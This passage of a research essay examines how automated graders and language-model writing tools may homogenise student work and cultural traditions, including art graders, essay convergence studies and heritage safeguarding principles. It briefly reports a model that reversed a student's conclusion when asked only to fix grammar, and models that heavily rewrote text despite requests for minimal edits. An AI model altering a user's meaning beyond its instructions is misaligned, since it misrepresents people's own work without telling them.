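A grader can produce differences like these without being biased against originality. If it assigned creativity scores at random, all three groups would average about the same, so it would overrate the group that instructors scored lowest and underrate the others. A network whose scores correlate with the instructors' at only 0.18 is not far from scoring at random.

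The paper also argues that the network compressed scores and pulled original work towards the mean. But the network's creativity scores had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.97 for the instructors', and its scores on the other three criteria were also more spread out. *Culturally and linguistically "Blind" or Biased?*, a study of science drawings by multilingual elementary pupils, did find compression. The network it examined tended to give mid-range scores, while teachers used more of the scale.

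The better evidence comes from the artworks on which the network's and the instructor's scores differed by at least two points. The researchers attributed 38% of these disagreements to abstract composition, 27% to unconventional colour, 22% to symbolic or metaphorical content and 13% to mixed styles. In some cases they examined, the instructor saw a deliberate choice and the network gave a low score. It is therefore plausible that the network penalises abstraction. However, the researchers don't report what share of all 180 works was abstract. If it was 38%, the network was no more likely to differ this much from the instructor on abstract works than on the rest.

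The four categories don't include cultural expression. The rubric deliberately left out culturally specific symbols, and nobody recorded which works drew on Kazakh or other traditions. To test the claim, researchers could ask students to make two versions of the same design, one with a traditional Kazakh pattern and one with a plain geometric pattern. The network would then score the pairs that instructors had judged equally good.

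### Why some picture graders look much better

*Fine-Tuning a Large Vision-Language Model for Artwork's Scoring and Critique* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 between its model's scores and those of human experts. The 1,000 pictures were 750 children's paintings from a stock-image site, 200 paintings by professional artists and 50 masterpieces such as the *Mona Lisa*. A program could get a high correlation on this mixture largely by telling children's paintings from professional ones. An art teacher has to compare 30 pictures by children of the same age, which is much harder.

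The model also received a description of each picture. The masterpieces' descriptions were short art history notes or comments by the artists, which could easily reveal that a picture was famous. Most of the children's paintings came from English-speaking countries, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the model on work from other cultures.

A much larger test of cultural bias examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers of image generators use to select attractive training pictures, not to grade students. They often keep pictures that score at least 6.5. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the program on about 330,000 artworks. Among images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 35 of 2,289 European paintings reached 6.5, but none of the 13,054 works of Islamic art or the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania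 and the ancient Americas did.

Part of this difference comes from the type of object. Only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects reached 6.5, so the program seems to score flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. But its scores also differed sharply among paintings. On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, it gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortes, a painter of Paris street scenes. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high.

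Taylor and colleagues found that the program's training scores came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The audit can't prove that these people's taste caused the pattern, but one would expect a grader that learns from ratings to learn the raters' taste. A school that marked art with such a program would give pupils a strong reason to paint realistic landscapes and portraits.

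Newer general-purpose models may be less biased towards one style. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that 13 of 15 models wrote better-rated critiques of Western art than of Chinese art, but the gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.2. However, a model that writes good critiques may not mark fairly, and the test didn't involve students' work.

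### How would pupils respond?

None of these studies measured whether pupils changed how they write or draw. In Kazakhstan, the network scored the artworks after the course had ended and the grades were final, so students had no chance to adapt. In a survey, 80% of respondents agreed that the network helped clarify the assessment criteria, and 63% thought it was more objective than a person. Students who trust a grader may be more willing to change their work to suit it, even on creativity, where this network's scores were nearly useless.

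There may be little adaptation to observe yet. Li (2025), in *Beyond the bubble sheet*, reports that Chinese schools use AI grading mainly for questions with objective answers. Pupils in Shanghai must take a writing test, and the results go into their school records. *Combining Multi-Scale Fusion and Attentional Mechanisms for Assessing Writing Accuracy* (2025) describes a network, intended for that test, that recognised 98.6% of handwritten characters correctly. The network identifies which character a pupil wrote but doesn't judge how well it was written. If examiners used recognition as a proxy for quality, pupils would have a reason to avoid forms that the network might misread, but they could otherwise write as they liked.

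Pupils who practise with a grader might otherwise have no teacher. According to official figures cited by Mitamura and Kataoka, the number of people working in calligraphy instruction businesses in Japan fell by a third between 2012 and 2021. UNESCO lists the tradition as heritage, and as with graded music exams, practice that follows one model may be better for it than no practice at all. A printed workbook like Tian's also gives every reader the same model.

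Researchers could separate the grader's influence from the workbook's by giving every class the same workbook and varying only the grader. Some classes would practise with a grader modelled on one master's writing, some with a grader modelled on another's, and some with no grader. If pupils' writing moved towards that of their grader's master, the grader would be the likely cause. An ordinary handwritten note from each pupil several months later would show whether the change had spread beyond graded work.

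## Does writing with language models make texts more alike?

Writing with a language model usually makes texts more alike when the model supplies much of the wording. The size of the effect depends on the model, what the writer asks for and what researchers measure. Published writing has also converged in some respects, but part of that change began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. None of the studies below tested whether automated graders add to the effect by giving students a reason to use a model for their prose.

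### How to tell whether texts are alike

The simplest measure is variety of vocabulary, often calculated as the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

The ratio of different words to total words in "The dog chased the cat" is four to five, or 0.8. This ratio measures variety within a single text. If thirty students handed in the same richly worded essay, every copy would get a high ratio even though the essays didn't differ from each other. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so researchers have to compare texts of similar length or correct for the difference.

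To compare texts with each other, researchers often use embeddings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists, u and v, is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two essays compares the lists of numbers that represent them. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If the average over all pairs of essays rises, the essays have become more alike. But the measure combines topic, opinion and style, so it doesn't show which of them converged. Two essays that use nearly the same words to reach opposite conclusions can get a high score.

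A third method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts by author or group. If it can no longer distinguish Indian essays from American ones, the groups have become more alike, but people within each group may still differ as much as ever. Suppose half the writers in each country are formal and half are chatty. Formality then doesn't help the classifier identify a writer's country, but a reader would still notice the variety. A classifier can also fail simply because the new texts differ from the ones it was trained on.

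The position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticises the common practice of comparing one AI text with one human text. That comparison can't show whether many AI texts resemble each other.

### Experiments with writers

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. They measured how much the essays' key points overlapped, using the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Both models contributed similar amounts of text, but only InstructGPT made a statistically significant difference, so the tuning seems to have mattered more than simply using a model.

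This kind of tuning rewards a model for writing text that people prefer. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites research in which it made models' output less varied in style. Developers routinely tune today's chatbots this way, so InstructGPT is more like the chatbots students use than GPT-3 is.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which some short-story writers received ideas from a language model. Evaluators found their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than those by people working alone, and less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with the model's ideas also resembled each other more. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits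 from the tool while writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen writers in each group got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

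The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without a language model's suggestions and 0.54 with them. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two nationalities apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5% with suggestions. On the emails asking for leave, which give little occasion to mention national dishes or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on those emails.

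The model's suggestions moved Indian writers towards American style more than they moved American writers towards Indian style. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described customs such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Yet the Indian writers' type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety, rose to the American level, so a study that measured only vocabulary would have found a gain in variety.

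Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. The significance test for cosine similarity overstates the certainty, because it treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them. The increase in similarity was a little under half a standard deviation, which is still substantial for suggestions of ten words or fewer.

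How much a person relies on the model also seems to matter. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of the people with access, 28 used it to generate little or none of their text. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the essays by these 28 were mixed in with those of the group without access, while the heavy users' essays formed a separate, tight cluster. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without access. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

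This experiment assigned access to a language model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, which would explain some of the neutral essays. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an important counterexample, an experiment with students that found no convergence. Students with access to AI submitted essays that contained detectably more AI text, but the essays were no more alike than those of students without access. Access to AI also barely changed the essays' length, readability or variety of vocabulary. When the students wrote without AI a week later, the traces of AI text disappeared.

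### When a model rewrites finished work

Many people write a draft and then ask a model to polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. Three models either rephrased each text or corrected its syntax and grammar. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after the edits.

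In ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and source, the variance fell by 16–31%. A fall of 25% means that texts are typically about 13% closer to the average. In the other two combinations, the variance halved when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories and rose by 23% when the same model corrected the abstracts. So even correction can affect different kinds of writing differently.

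Rewriting also hid clues about the writers. Programs that predicted a writer's age, politics or personality did worse on the rewritten texts, although still better than chance. The programs were trained on texts that had not been rewritten, so some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar style rather than missing clues.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared revisions by students with revisions by language models. The students' revisions came from 86 university students who, in 2021, wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models from 2025. They measured the change in wording with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The divergence between draft and revision was typically 0.2–0.3 for the students. It averaged 0.48 for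 Claude Haiku, which changed the wording least of the three models, and was nearly triple the students' figure for GPT-5 mini.

The models removed 40–60% of pronouns, and 31–56% even when asked for minimal edits. One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the point, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting preserved meaning, but they judged this by the similarity of embeddings, which can stay high when an edit swaps two words and reverses a conclusion.

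The models also moved nearly all the essays in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the essays became more alike, because they can all move the same way and stay as far apart as before, as the three pianists' tempos did under the reward for speed.

Inoshita and colleagues did measure the spread. They had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays under three different instructions, and GPT-5 scored the results. Quality is out of 6 in this table, and the other columns give standard deviations on five-point scales:

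| Instruction | Average quality | Spread of cohesion | Spread of argument depth | Spread of originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student's own essay) | 2.69 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Improve the essay | 4.55 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | 4.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Rewrite it in your own way | 4.74 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The model made the essays more alike in some ways and more varied in others. The variance in cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect, fell by 68–78%. Argument depth became more varied when the model was told to strengthen the argument, but less varied under the other two instructions. Under all three instructions, the essays differed more in how many viewpoints they covered.

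The scores may exaggerate how much variation in cohesion was lost. GPT-5 gave most of the revised essays about 4 out of 5, and might have given that score to any competently connected essay. A teacher might have distinguished between essays that GPT-5 scored the same, especially since other LLM graders also tend to give similar marks.

### Has published writing become more alike?

Sourati and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variance in complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, it had been rising slightly in the news articles and already declining in the abstracts, where it then fell nearly three times as fast.

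The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for the stories and the abstracts but not for the news. The test on the stories used delays of up to 20 months on only 83 months of data, so it only weakly supports a causal claim. The study also had no comparison group of similar writers without language models. The timing fits an effect of ChatGPT, and the rewriting experiment provides a mechanism, but other changes after November 2022 could have contributed.

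Evidence from a longer period is less clear. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 44 proceedings, dated 1982 to 2026, of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary was 19% more varied in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, on a measure that corrects for text length, and sentence lengths did not become more regular.

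Shared phrasing increased. The researchers sampled 25 papers from each year and counted the four-word sequences that occurred in at least two of them. These made up 0.37–0.41% of all distinct four-word sequences from 2009 to 2020 and 0.42–0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The first CHI authors who could have used ChatGPT submitted their papers in September 2023, so ChatGPT can't have started the rise. If it were the main cause, the share would also probably be highest in 2026.

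This measure is easily distorted. At first, many of the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from the publisher's copyright notice, which the researchers then removed.

The influence of language models is clearer in individual words. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026. Authors may have started deleting it because readers associated it with AI, much as language-test candidates dropped templates that Pearson could detect, or newer models may use it less. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated a change in style that had already begun. They can't fully separate the models' influence from other changes, because the conference also nearly tripled in size, attracted new authors and shifted towards AI as a subject.

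Evidence on authors' native languages also points to an earlier start. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to guess whether the authors of a paper on language technology were native speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The classifiers saw only the title and abstract, and guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time:

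| Papers published | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Accuracy with Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Only the first drop was statistically significant. It coincided with Google's release of much better machine translation in 2016. With 400 papers per period, the study could have missed a modest further effect of language models. The researchers also inferred native languages from authors' names and workplaces, and the topics and authors changed over time.

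The decline varied between groups. Japanese and British authors became much harder to identify, and Gemma 3 mostly misclassified the British ones as American. Chinese authors remained as easy to identify as before. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which would leave different traces, but they have no data on who used which model. If they are right, using different tools may preserve differences between groups, as the different standards of the two piano competitions did.

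When Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the abstracts, traces of the authors' native languages weakened more than they had over the whole period. In one combination, the classifier's F1 score on the oldest abstracts fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The researchers treat this as an upper bound on the models' effect, because many authors don't use a model and others use one for only a few sentences.

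### Gains for weaker writers, and prompts for variety

Some convergence is desirable. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, a simple request for improvement raised cohesion scores from 2.09 to 4.07 in the least cohesive third of essays, and from 3.49 to 4.12 in the top third. Few teachers would object if a class's essays became more alike because the disjointed ones now made sense. The loss of variety is more serious when the same tool replaces an account of a family's Diwali with a description of a generic celebration.

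Writers who could gain the most from a tool may also give up more of their own style. In the autocomplete experiment, Indian participants took 53% of their text from the model, compared with 42% for Americans. Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, but each accepted suggestion saved Indian participants less time, and they had to modify suggestions more often.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that losses of diversity depend on how people and AI work together. The results for argument depth and the difference between light and heavy users give this some support. Context supplied by the writer can also help. When Agarwal and colleagues tried GPT-4o, it made Indian suggestions only after the preceding text was about India.

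Users can ask for variety, and developers can train models to provide it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani review methods such as giving a model more diverse examples, but warn that these may change only the surface of the text. It is also unclear whether the added variety reflects real differences between people, since a model can write a different opening for each of thirty students without any of them sounding like the student.

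*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* shows theoretically that models that learn from each author's own writing can preserve differences between authors. But students need a reason to use models this way, and grading may discourage them.

### What a grader could add

Graders and writing tools could reinforce each other in a loop:

1. An automated grader gives high marks to polished, conventional prose.
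2. Students use a language model to produce it.
3. Their essays become more alike.
4. Developers train the next grader on those essays, and it learns to treat the narrower range as normal.

There is fairly good evidence that automated graders score machine-written or machine-revised essays more highly. E-rater gave machine-written essays higher marks than trained raters did, and GPT-5 scored the revised student essays 1.5 to 2 points higher than the originals. Of the three revision instructions, "Rewrite it in your own way" earned the highest average score and left the least variety in argument depth and originality. The instruction that made argument depth more varied earned the lowest average. A student who tried all three and kept the highest-scoring version would usually end up with the kind of rewrite that leaves less variety among essays.

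Students use language models. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. But these counts don't show why students used the models. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, nearly half the people with access to a language model relied on it heavily, even though no grade was at stake. Human teachers also reward polished prose, so students would have a reason to use a model even if no machine graded them.

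Several experiments found that writing with a language model makes texts more alike, but at least one found no such effect. The effect can't occur where students have no access to a model, as in a supervised exam. It is more likely in coursework, application essays and practice at home.

Nobody in these studies tested what a grader learns when trained on AI-assisted essays. That would depend on where the scores came from. Human raters might tire of essays that all sound the same and mark them down, and a grader trained on their scores would learn to mark them down too. If developers used a language model's scores instead, nothing would correct that model's preferences. Either way, unassisted essays would make up a smaller share of the training data, so errors in scoring them would have less effect on training.

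*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* shows that retraining can move the shared norm without changing the differences between writers, provided they all conform to the same degree. This resembles the pianists' drifting standard. A grader could still reduce variety by rewarding conformity more.

Peer review at a large AI conference is the closest real case of AI judging work that people may have written with AI. A detector classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as AI-generated, although the rules forbade this. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI review. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average, and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Authors who noticed this would have a reason to change what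 they emphasise. The researchers didn't test whether any did, or whether AI reviews favoured papers written with AI.

Automated grading also shapes the writing tools themselves. To tune a model with human feedback, developers typically train a second program to predict which texts people will prefer, then adjust the model so that its texts score well. Padmakumar and He's comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT suggests that this tuning can make what people write with the model less varied. Students who use a tuned chatbot may therefore take on preferences learned from one set of raters before a teacher or an automated grader reads their work.

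### Separating the grader from the writing tool

Researchers could randomly assign classes to write with or without a language model, and with or without scores from an automated grader. Students would write on the same topics for a term and could revise after each score. The top row of this table uses the averages from the autocomplete experiment, and the bottom row is invented:

| Average similarity between essays | Writing alone | Writing with a model |
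|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Automated score | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Here the grader adds 0.01 when students write alone and 0.06 when they write with a model. The extra 0.05 would be the combined effect of the grader and the model, as expected from the loop. If the bottom-right figure were 0.55, the grader would have added no more with the model than without it.

In some classes, people should score the essays as quickly as the machine does and with the same rubric, so that the experiment can distinguish the effect of a machine's scores from the effect of being graded at all. The software should also record how much text each student takes from the model, to show whether scores make students rely on it more. An ungraded essay, written without a model several weeks later, would show whether students' own style had changed.

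To test the last part of the loop, the researchers could train one grader on essays from the classes that used a language model and another on essays from the classes that did not, using human scores for both. Both graders would then mark unassisted essays by new students. If the first grader gave these essays lower marks than the second did, and human raters did not agree with the lower marks, the writing tool would have changed the standard by which students who never used it are graded.

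## What do the principles of heritage safeguarding imply for graded traditions?

UNESCO's rules on living heritage don't forbid exams or automated graders. They give the people who practise a tradition the main say in judging it, and they treat change as normal, so they support some objections to grading and weaken others. The rules offer little protection against a narrow standard chosen by a tradition's own organisations. Recent UN reports warn that AI could make culture more uniform, but they mostly discuss software that generates or recommends works.

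### What counts as heritage

The main treaty is the *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. More than 90% of UNESCO's member states had ratified it by 2018, according to *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), which also contains the rules for applying the treaty.

The Convention defines intangible cultural heritage as the practices, expressions, knowledge and skills that communities, groups and sometimes individuals recognise as part of their cultural heritage. People pass it on from generation to generation and constantly recreate it in response to their surroundings and history. A practice can therefore change a lot and still qualify, but somebody has to regard it as their heritage. Guzheng playing and North Kerry step dancing fit this definition, but a five-paragraph essay for a state test presumably doesn't,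 so these principles apply to school essays only by analogy.

The Convention covers language as a "vehicle" of heritage, in the category of oral traditions, so it more clearly covers the songs and stories that depend on a language than the language itself. Taking marks off for regional pronunciation does not by itself put China's Putonghua test in conflict with the Convention. The test would be more of a concern if it led families to stop speaking the language of their local opera.

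Safeguarding means ensuring that heritage remains viable, through measures such as documentation, teaching and revitalization. A grading app could make a tradition much more viable but much less varied. Suppose that 20 elderly fiddlers each have their own style but no pupils, and the app then attracts 2,000 young players who all play in one style.

Countries report progress under a framework whose long-term goals include the continued practice of heritage and respect for its diversity. But none of the framework's 26 core indicators measures how much performers within a single tradition differ, so a government could report the fiddle app as a success without mentioning the lost styles.

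### What binds governments and what only guides them

The texts differ in how much they demand:

| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 12 of the Convention | Taking the measures needed to safeguard heritage, identifying it with communities' participation, keeping inventories | States "shall" do this |
| Articles 13 to 15 | Policy, research, education, the widest possible participation of communities | States "shall endeavour" to do this |
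| Operational Directives | Detailed advice, for example on schools, contests and the media | Mostly encouragement |
| Ethical Principles (2015) | Good practice for governments, organisations and individuals | Aspirational |

Even the Convention's firmest duty leaves each government to decide which measures are necessary. The Convention binds states, not exam boards or software companies, and it doesn't mention graded exams. A ministry that ran an exam in a traditional art would still have to consider its obligations under the treaty.

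Several of the 12 ethical principles are also relevant to grading. Communities should have the primary role in safeguarding their own heritage and a significant role in deciding what threatens it. Anyone whose actions might affect a tradition should carefully assess the effects, including long-term effects. Heritage should not be subject to "external judgements of value or worth".

That last phrase concerns the worth of the heritage, not the skill of a pupil, so it doesn't ban outside graders. A teacher can give someone 6 out of 10 for a pipa piece without judging pipa music itself. The distinction no longer holds if a program regularly gives equally skilled players 8 for one region's style and 6 for another's, because pupils would then learn from their scores that one style is worth less.

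Under another principle, people should respect the "dynamic and living nature" of heritage and not let authenticity become an obstacle to safeguarding it. This weakens a common complaint about grading, because a difference between how young pipers and their grandparents sound doesn't alone show that anything has gone wrong. A critic would have to show that grading had threatened the tradition's survival, taken control away from its practitioners or reduced its diversity.

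The directives also encourage states to support contests and encourage technology institutions to develop interactive programs and games for young people. At the same time, they recommend apprenticeships, lessons adapted to local circumstances, and involving practitioners in designing courses.

### Can recognition itself standardize a tradition?

Some heritage scholars think that official recognition changes the practices it is supposed to protect. The folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued, using UNESCO's earlier list of "masterpieces" as her example, that valuing and regulating culture alters people's relationship to it. The legal scholar Lucas Lixinski argues that heritage law gives states and experts too much power and communities too little. Hafstein (2015), in *Intangible heritage as diagnosis, safeguarding as treatment*, compares safeguarding to a treatment that experts administer.

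Hafstein (2018) argues in *Intangible Heritage as a Festival* that safeguarding typically creates committees and associations, which take over decisions that many people used to make separately. Safeguarding also favours events such as festivals and competitions, so people begin to shape the practice for an audience.

Hafstein's main example is Vimbuza, a healing ritual of the Tumbuka people in northern Malawi. The name refers to both an illness and its treatment. The patients, mostly women, dance to drum rhythms associated with particular spirits, while other women sing and clap with growing intensity until the spirits release the patients. UNESCO put the dance on its Representative List of heritage in 2008.

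The folklorist Lisa Gilman, whose fieldwork Hafstein draws on, found that officials chose Vimbuza largely because researchers had already documented it, which made the application easier. Most healers regarded Vimbuza as medicine, not heritage. Several told Gilman that if the government was interested, it should act through the Ministry of Health.

After Vimbuza was listed as heritage, healers and dancers got an association with a code of conduct, meant to counter the bad image caused by "inappropriate practice". The safeguarding plan included a book, a museum exhibit and regular dance festivals. Some of the strongest supporters of heritage status were fundamentalist Christians and doctors, who preferred Vimbuza as a dance without the healing.

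Hafstein concludes that safeguarding has become the greatest threat to Vimbuza's vitality, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. Hafstein gives no figures for healers or patients before and after the listing, and according to UNESCO's description, Vimbuza already faced hostility from churches and modern medicine. Hafstein also doesn't compare how people danced, so the account doesn't show that the dances became more alike.

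It does show convincingly how recognition can change what a performance is for. A festival audience can admire the steps and drumming of Vimbuza, but no one is there to be healed. A program that graded Vimbuza might likewise measure rhythm and footwork accurately, but these would be poor proxies for a healer's skill.

Recognition can also help people practise a tradition. Hafstein cites a Vietnamese government report that the number of active clubs for *ca trù*, a tradition of sung poetry, rose from 20 to 60 after officials invested in them. The figure comes from the government responsible for the safeguarding and doesn't show whether the clubs sing in different ways, but the tradition is at least harder to wipe out with 60 clubs than with 20.

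### UNESCO's answer

UNESCO anticipated part of this criticism. In its directives, it warns against taking heritage out of context when publicising it, and encourages museums and archives to present it as constantly evolving. The bodies that evaluate nominations have also cautioned some governments against freezing or standardising the practices they submit.

Hafstein explains that the drafters deliberately left authenticity out of the Convention. Under the older World Heritage Convention, which covers monuments and sites, a building's authenticity had depended largely on whether it still contained its original materials. That test suited European stone monuments but not traditions that people keep alive by performing them or rebuilding in wood.

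Heritage recognition can still encourage claims of authenticity. In the Catalan town of Berga, many people regard other towns' fire festivals as copies of their own, the Patum. UNESCO's recognition of the Patum strengthened this belief, and the festival's name and image are now trademarks.

Both sides may be right, because UNESCO can discourage governments from freezing a tradition without controlling what happens locally. An association that writes a code of conduct still has to decide what counts as proper practice. Grading requires a more detailed decision, because a grader has to rank one performance of a dance above another, while a heritage list only has to describe the dance. An automated grader has to make that decision for every performance it receives.

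### Who should set the standard?

The developer of an automated grader chooses the recordings and the raters, and may thereby settle questions that a tradition had left open. Suppose that a style of singing has five regional schools and a company hires three raters from one conservatory. The raters may be excellent musicians, but singers from the other four regions have had no say in what counts as a good performance, and under the ethical principles they should have had one.

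The principles also call for consent that is "free, prior, sustained and informed". Sustained consent could be difficult for a developer to honor, because a master who objects to how the developer uses a recording might withdraw consent after the grader has been trained on it. Deleting the recording wouldn't remove its influence from the network, so the developer would have to retrain the grader without it.

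Community control still wouldn't guarantee variety. The Irish Dancing Commission was an organisation of dancers and teachers, yet it left out Molyneaux's versions. The principles include both community leadership and respect for cultural diversity, but give no guidance for cases where a community's leading organisation wants a single version.

The safeguarding principles do give minorities grounds for a claim. UNESCO's texts refer to "communities, groups and individuals", so Molyneaux's pupils could have claimed recognition as a group with its own heritage, though they would still have needed someone to listen to them.

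A third worry is that a score will displace a master's judgment. In many traditions, a master decides when a pupil has copied enough and may begin to vary the material. A grader that measures closeness to a recording applies the same standard in the tenth year as in the first. Most respondents in the Kazakhstan art study thought the network was more objective than a person, so a pupil who gets 95% from an app might trust the score even if the master calls the playing lifeless.

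UNESCO's reporting framework favours teaching by a master. One of its criteria is whether education includes the methods that communities themselves recognise for passing on their heritage. Education could meet this criterion if pupils used an app between lessons, but might not if the app replaced the lessons.

### What a grader could offer a tradition

The best argument for automated grading is a shortage of teachers. When UNESCO recognised the music of the guqin, a seven-stringed Chinese zither, in 2003, the instrument was thought to have fewer than 1,000 well-trained players and perhaps 50 masters. If each master could teach 20 pupils, only 1,000 people in a country of more than a billion could study with one. Software could check everyone else's tuning and notes at very little cost, and pupils with a master could spend more of each lesson on interpretation.

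Building a grader can also produce documentation, which the Convention counts as a form of safeguarding. A developer might record hundreds of players whose playing would otherwise go unrecorded. The recordings would be valuable even if the grader worked badly, as long as the developer kept the unusual ones. An archive should also keep ambiguous samples like those Lin and Chou removed from their calligraphy data, since some may be the last examples of a rare style.

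Some recordings shouldn't be in a shared collection. Communities may restrict who can hear a sacred song or learn a ritual, and the ethical principles ask outsiders to respect these customs even if this limits public access. A grader for such a song would need to stay under the community's control, or the community might reasonably decide not to have one.

Practitioners may also want a common standard. The Vimbuza association wrote its own code, and many music teachers in Toronto recommend graded exams. A standard can protect learners from incompetent teachers and help good teachers prove their skill. The principle of community leadership would be an odd reason to oppose a grader that the community had asked for.

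### Traditions that prize exact repetition

For some traditions, uniformity is part of the point. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, have passed them on by memory for over two thousand years, and try to keep every syllable and pitch accent unchanged. Students learn the same verse in several patterns. With four words numbered 1 to 4, the patterns go like this:

| Pattern | Order of the words |
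|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 2 3 4 |
| *Krama* | 1 2, 2 3, 3 4 |
| *Jata* | 1 2 2 1 1 2, 2 3 3 2 2 3, 3 4 4 3 3 4 |
| *Ghana*, first group | 1 2 2 1 1 2 3 3 2 1 1 2 3 |

The repetition works like an error-correcting code. Word 2 occurs five times in the first *ghana* group, so a student who has forgotten or altered it will probably be caught. Scoring students by their distance from a standard suits this kind of learning, because a good student is one who reproduces the teacher's recitation as closely as possible.

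Even in Vedic recitation, where reciters within a branch try to sound alike, there is more than one standard. More than a thousand branches once existed, but only 13 had survived when UNESCO recognised the tradition in 2003. Software didn't cause this loss, but a grader that used one surviving branch as the reference for everyone could make it worse. Comparing each student with the student's own branch could help all 13.

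A compromise between branches of a tradition would be worse than either branch. Suppose one school of chant holds a syllable for two beats and another holds it for six. In the model of the three pianists, a student from the second school who faced a grader from the first might settle on four beats. That would be wrong by the standards of both schools, whereas a pianist who compromised in the same way would only end up with a moderate tempo.

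### Grading Quran recitation

Quran recitation also combines strict rules with several accepted versions. The rules of *tajwid* govern how to pronounce each sound and how long to hold certain vowels. Muslims recognise several canonical readings of the text, which differ slightly in wording and pronunciation. In the opening chapter, the widespread Hafs reading has *māliki* ("owner"), while the Warsh reading, common in North and West Africa, has *maliki* ("king").

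Automated graders for recitation already exist. Tarteel, a phone app, highlights words that people miss or get wrong when they recite from memory. As in a read-aloud language test, the program has the expected words in advance. But a program that had only the Hafs reading could flag *maliki* as a mistake, even though a teacher in Morocco would expect that word.

A grader of *tajwid* also has to allow for pace. It could do this by comparing vowels within the same recitation:

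relative length = duration of the long vowel / duration of a short vowel

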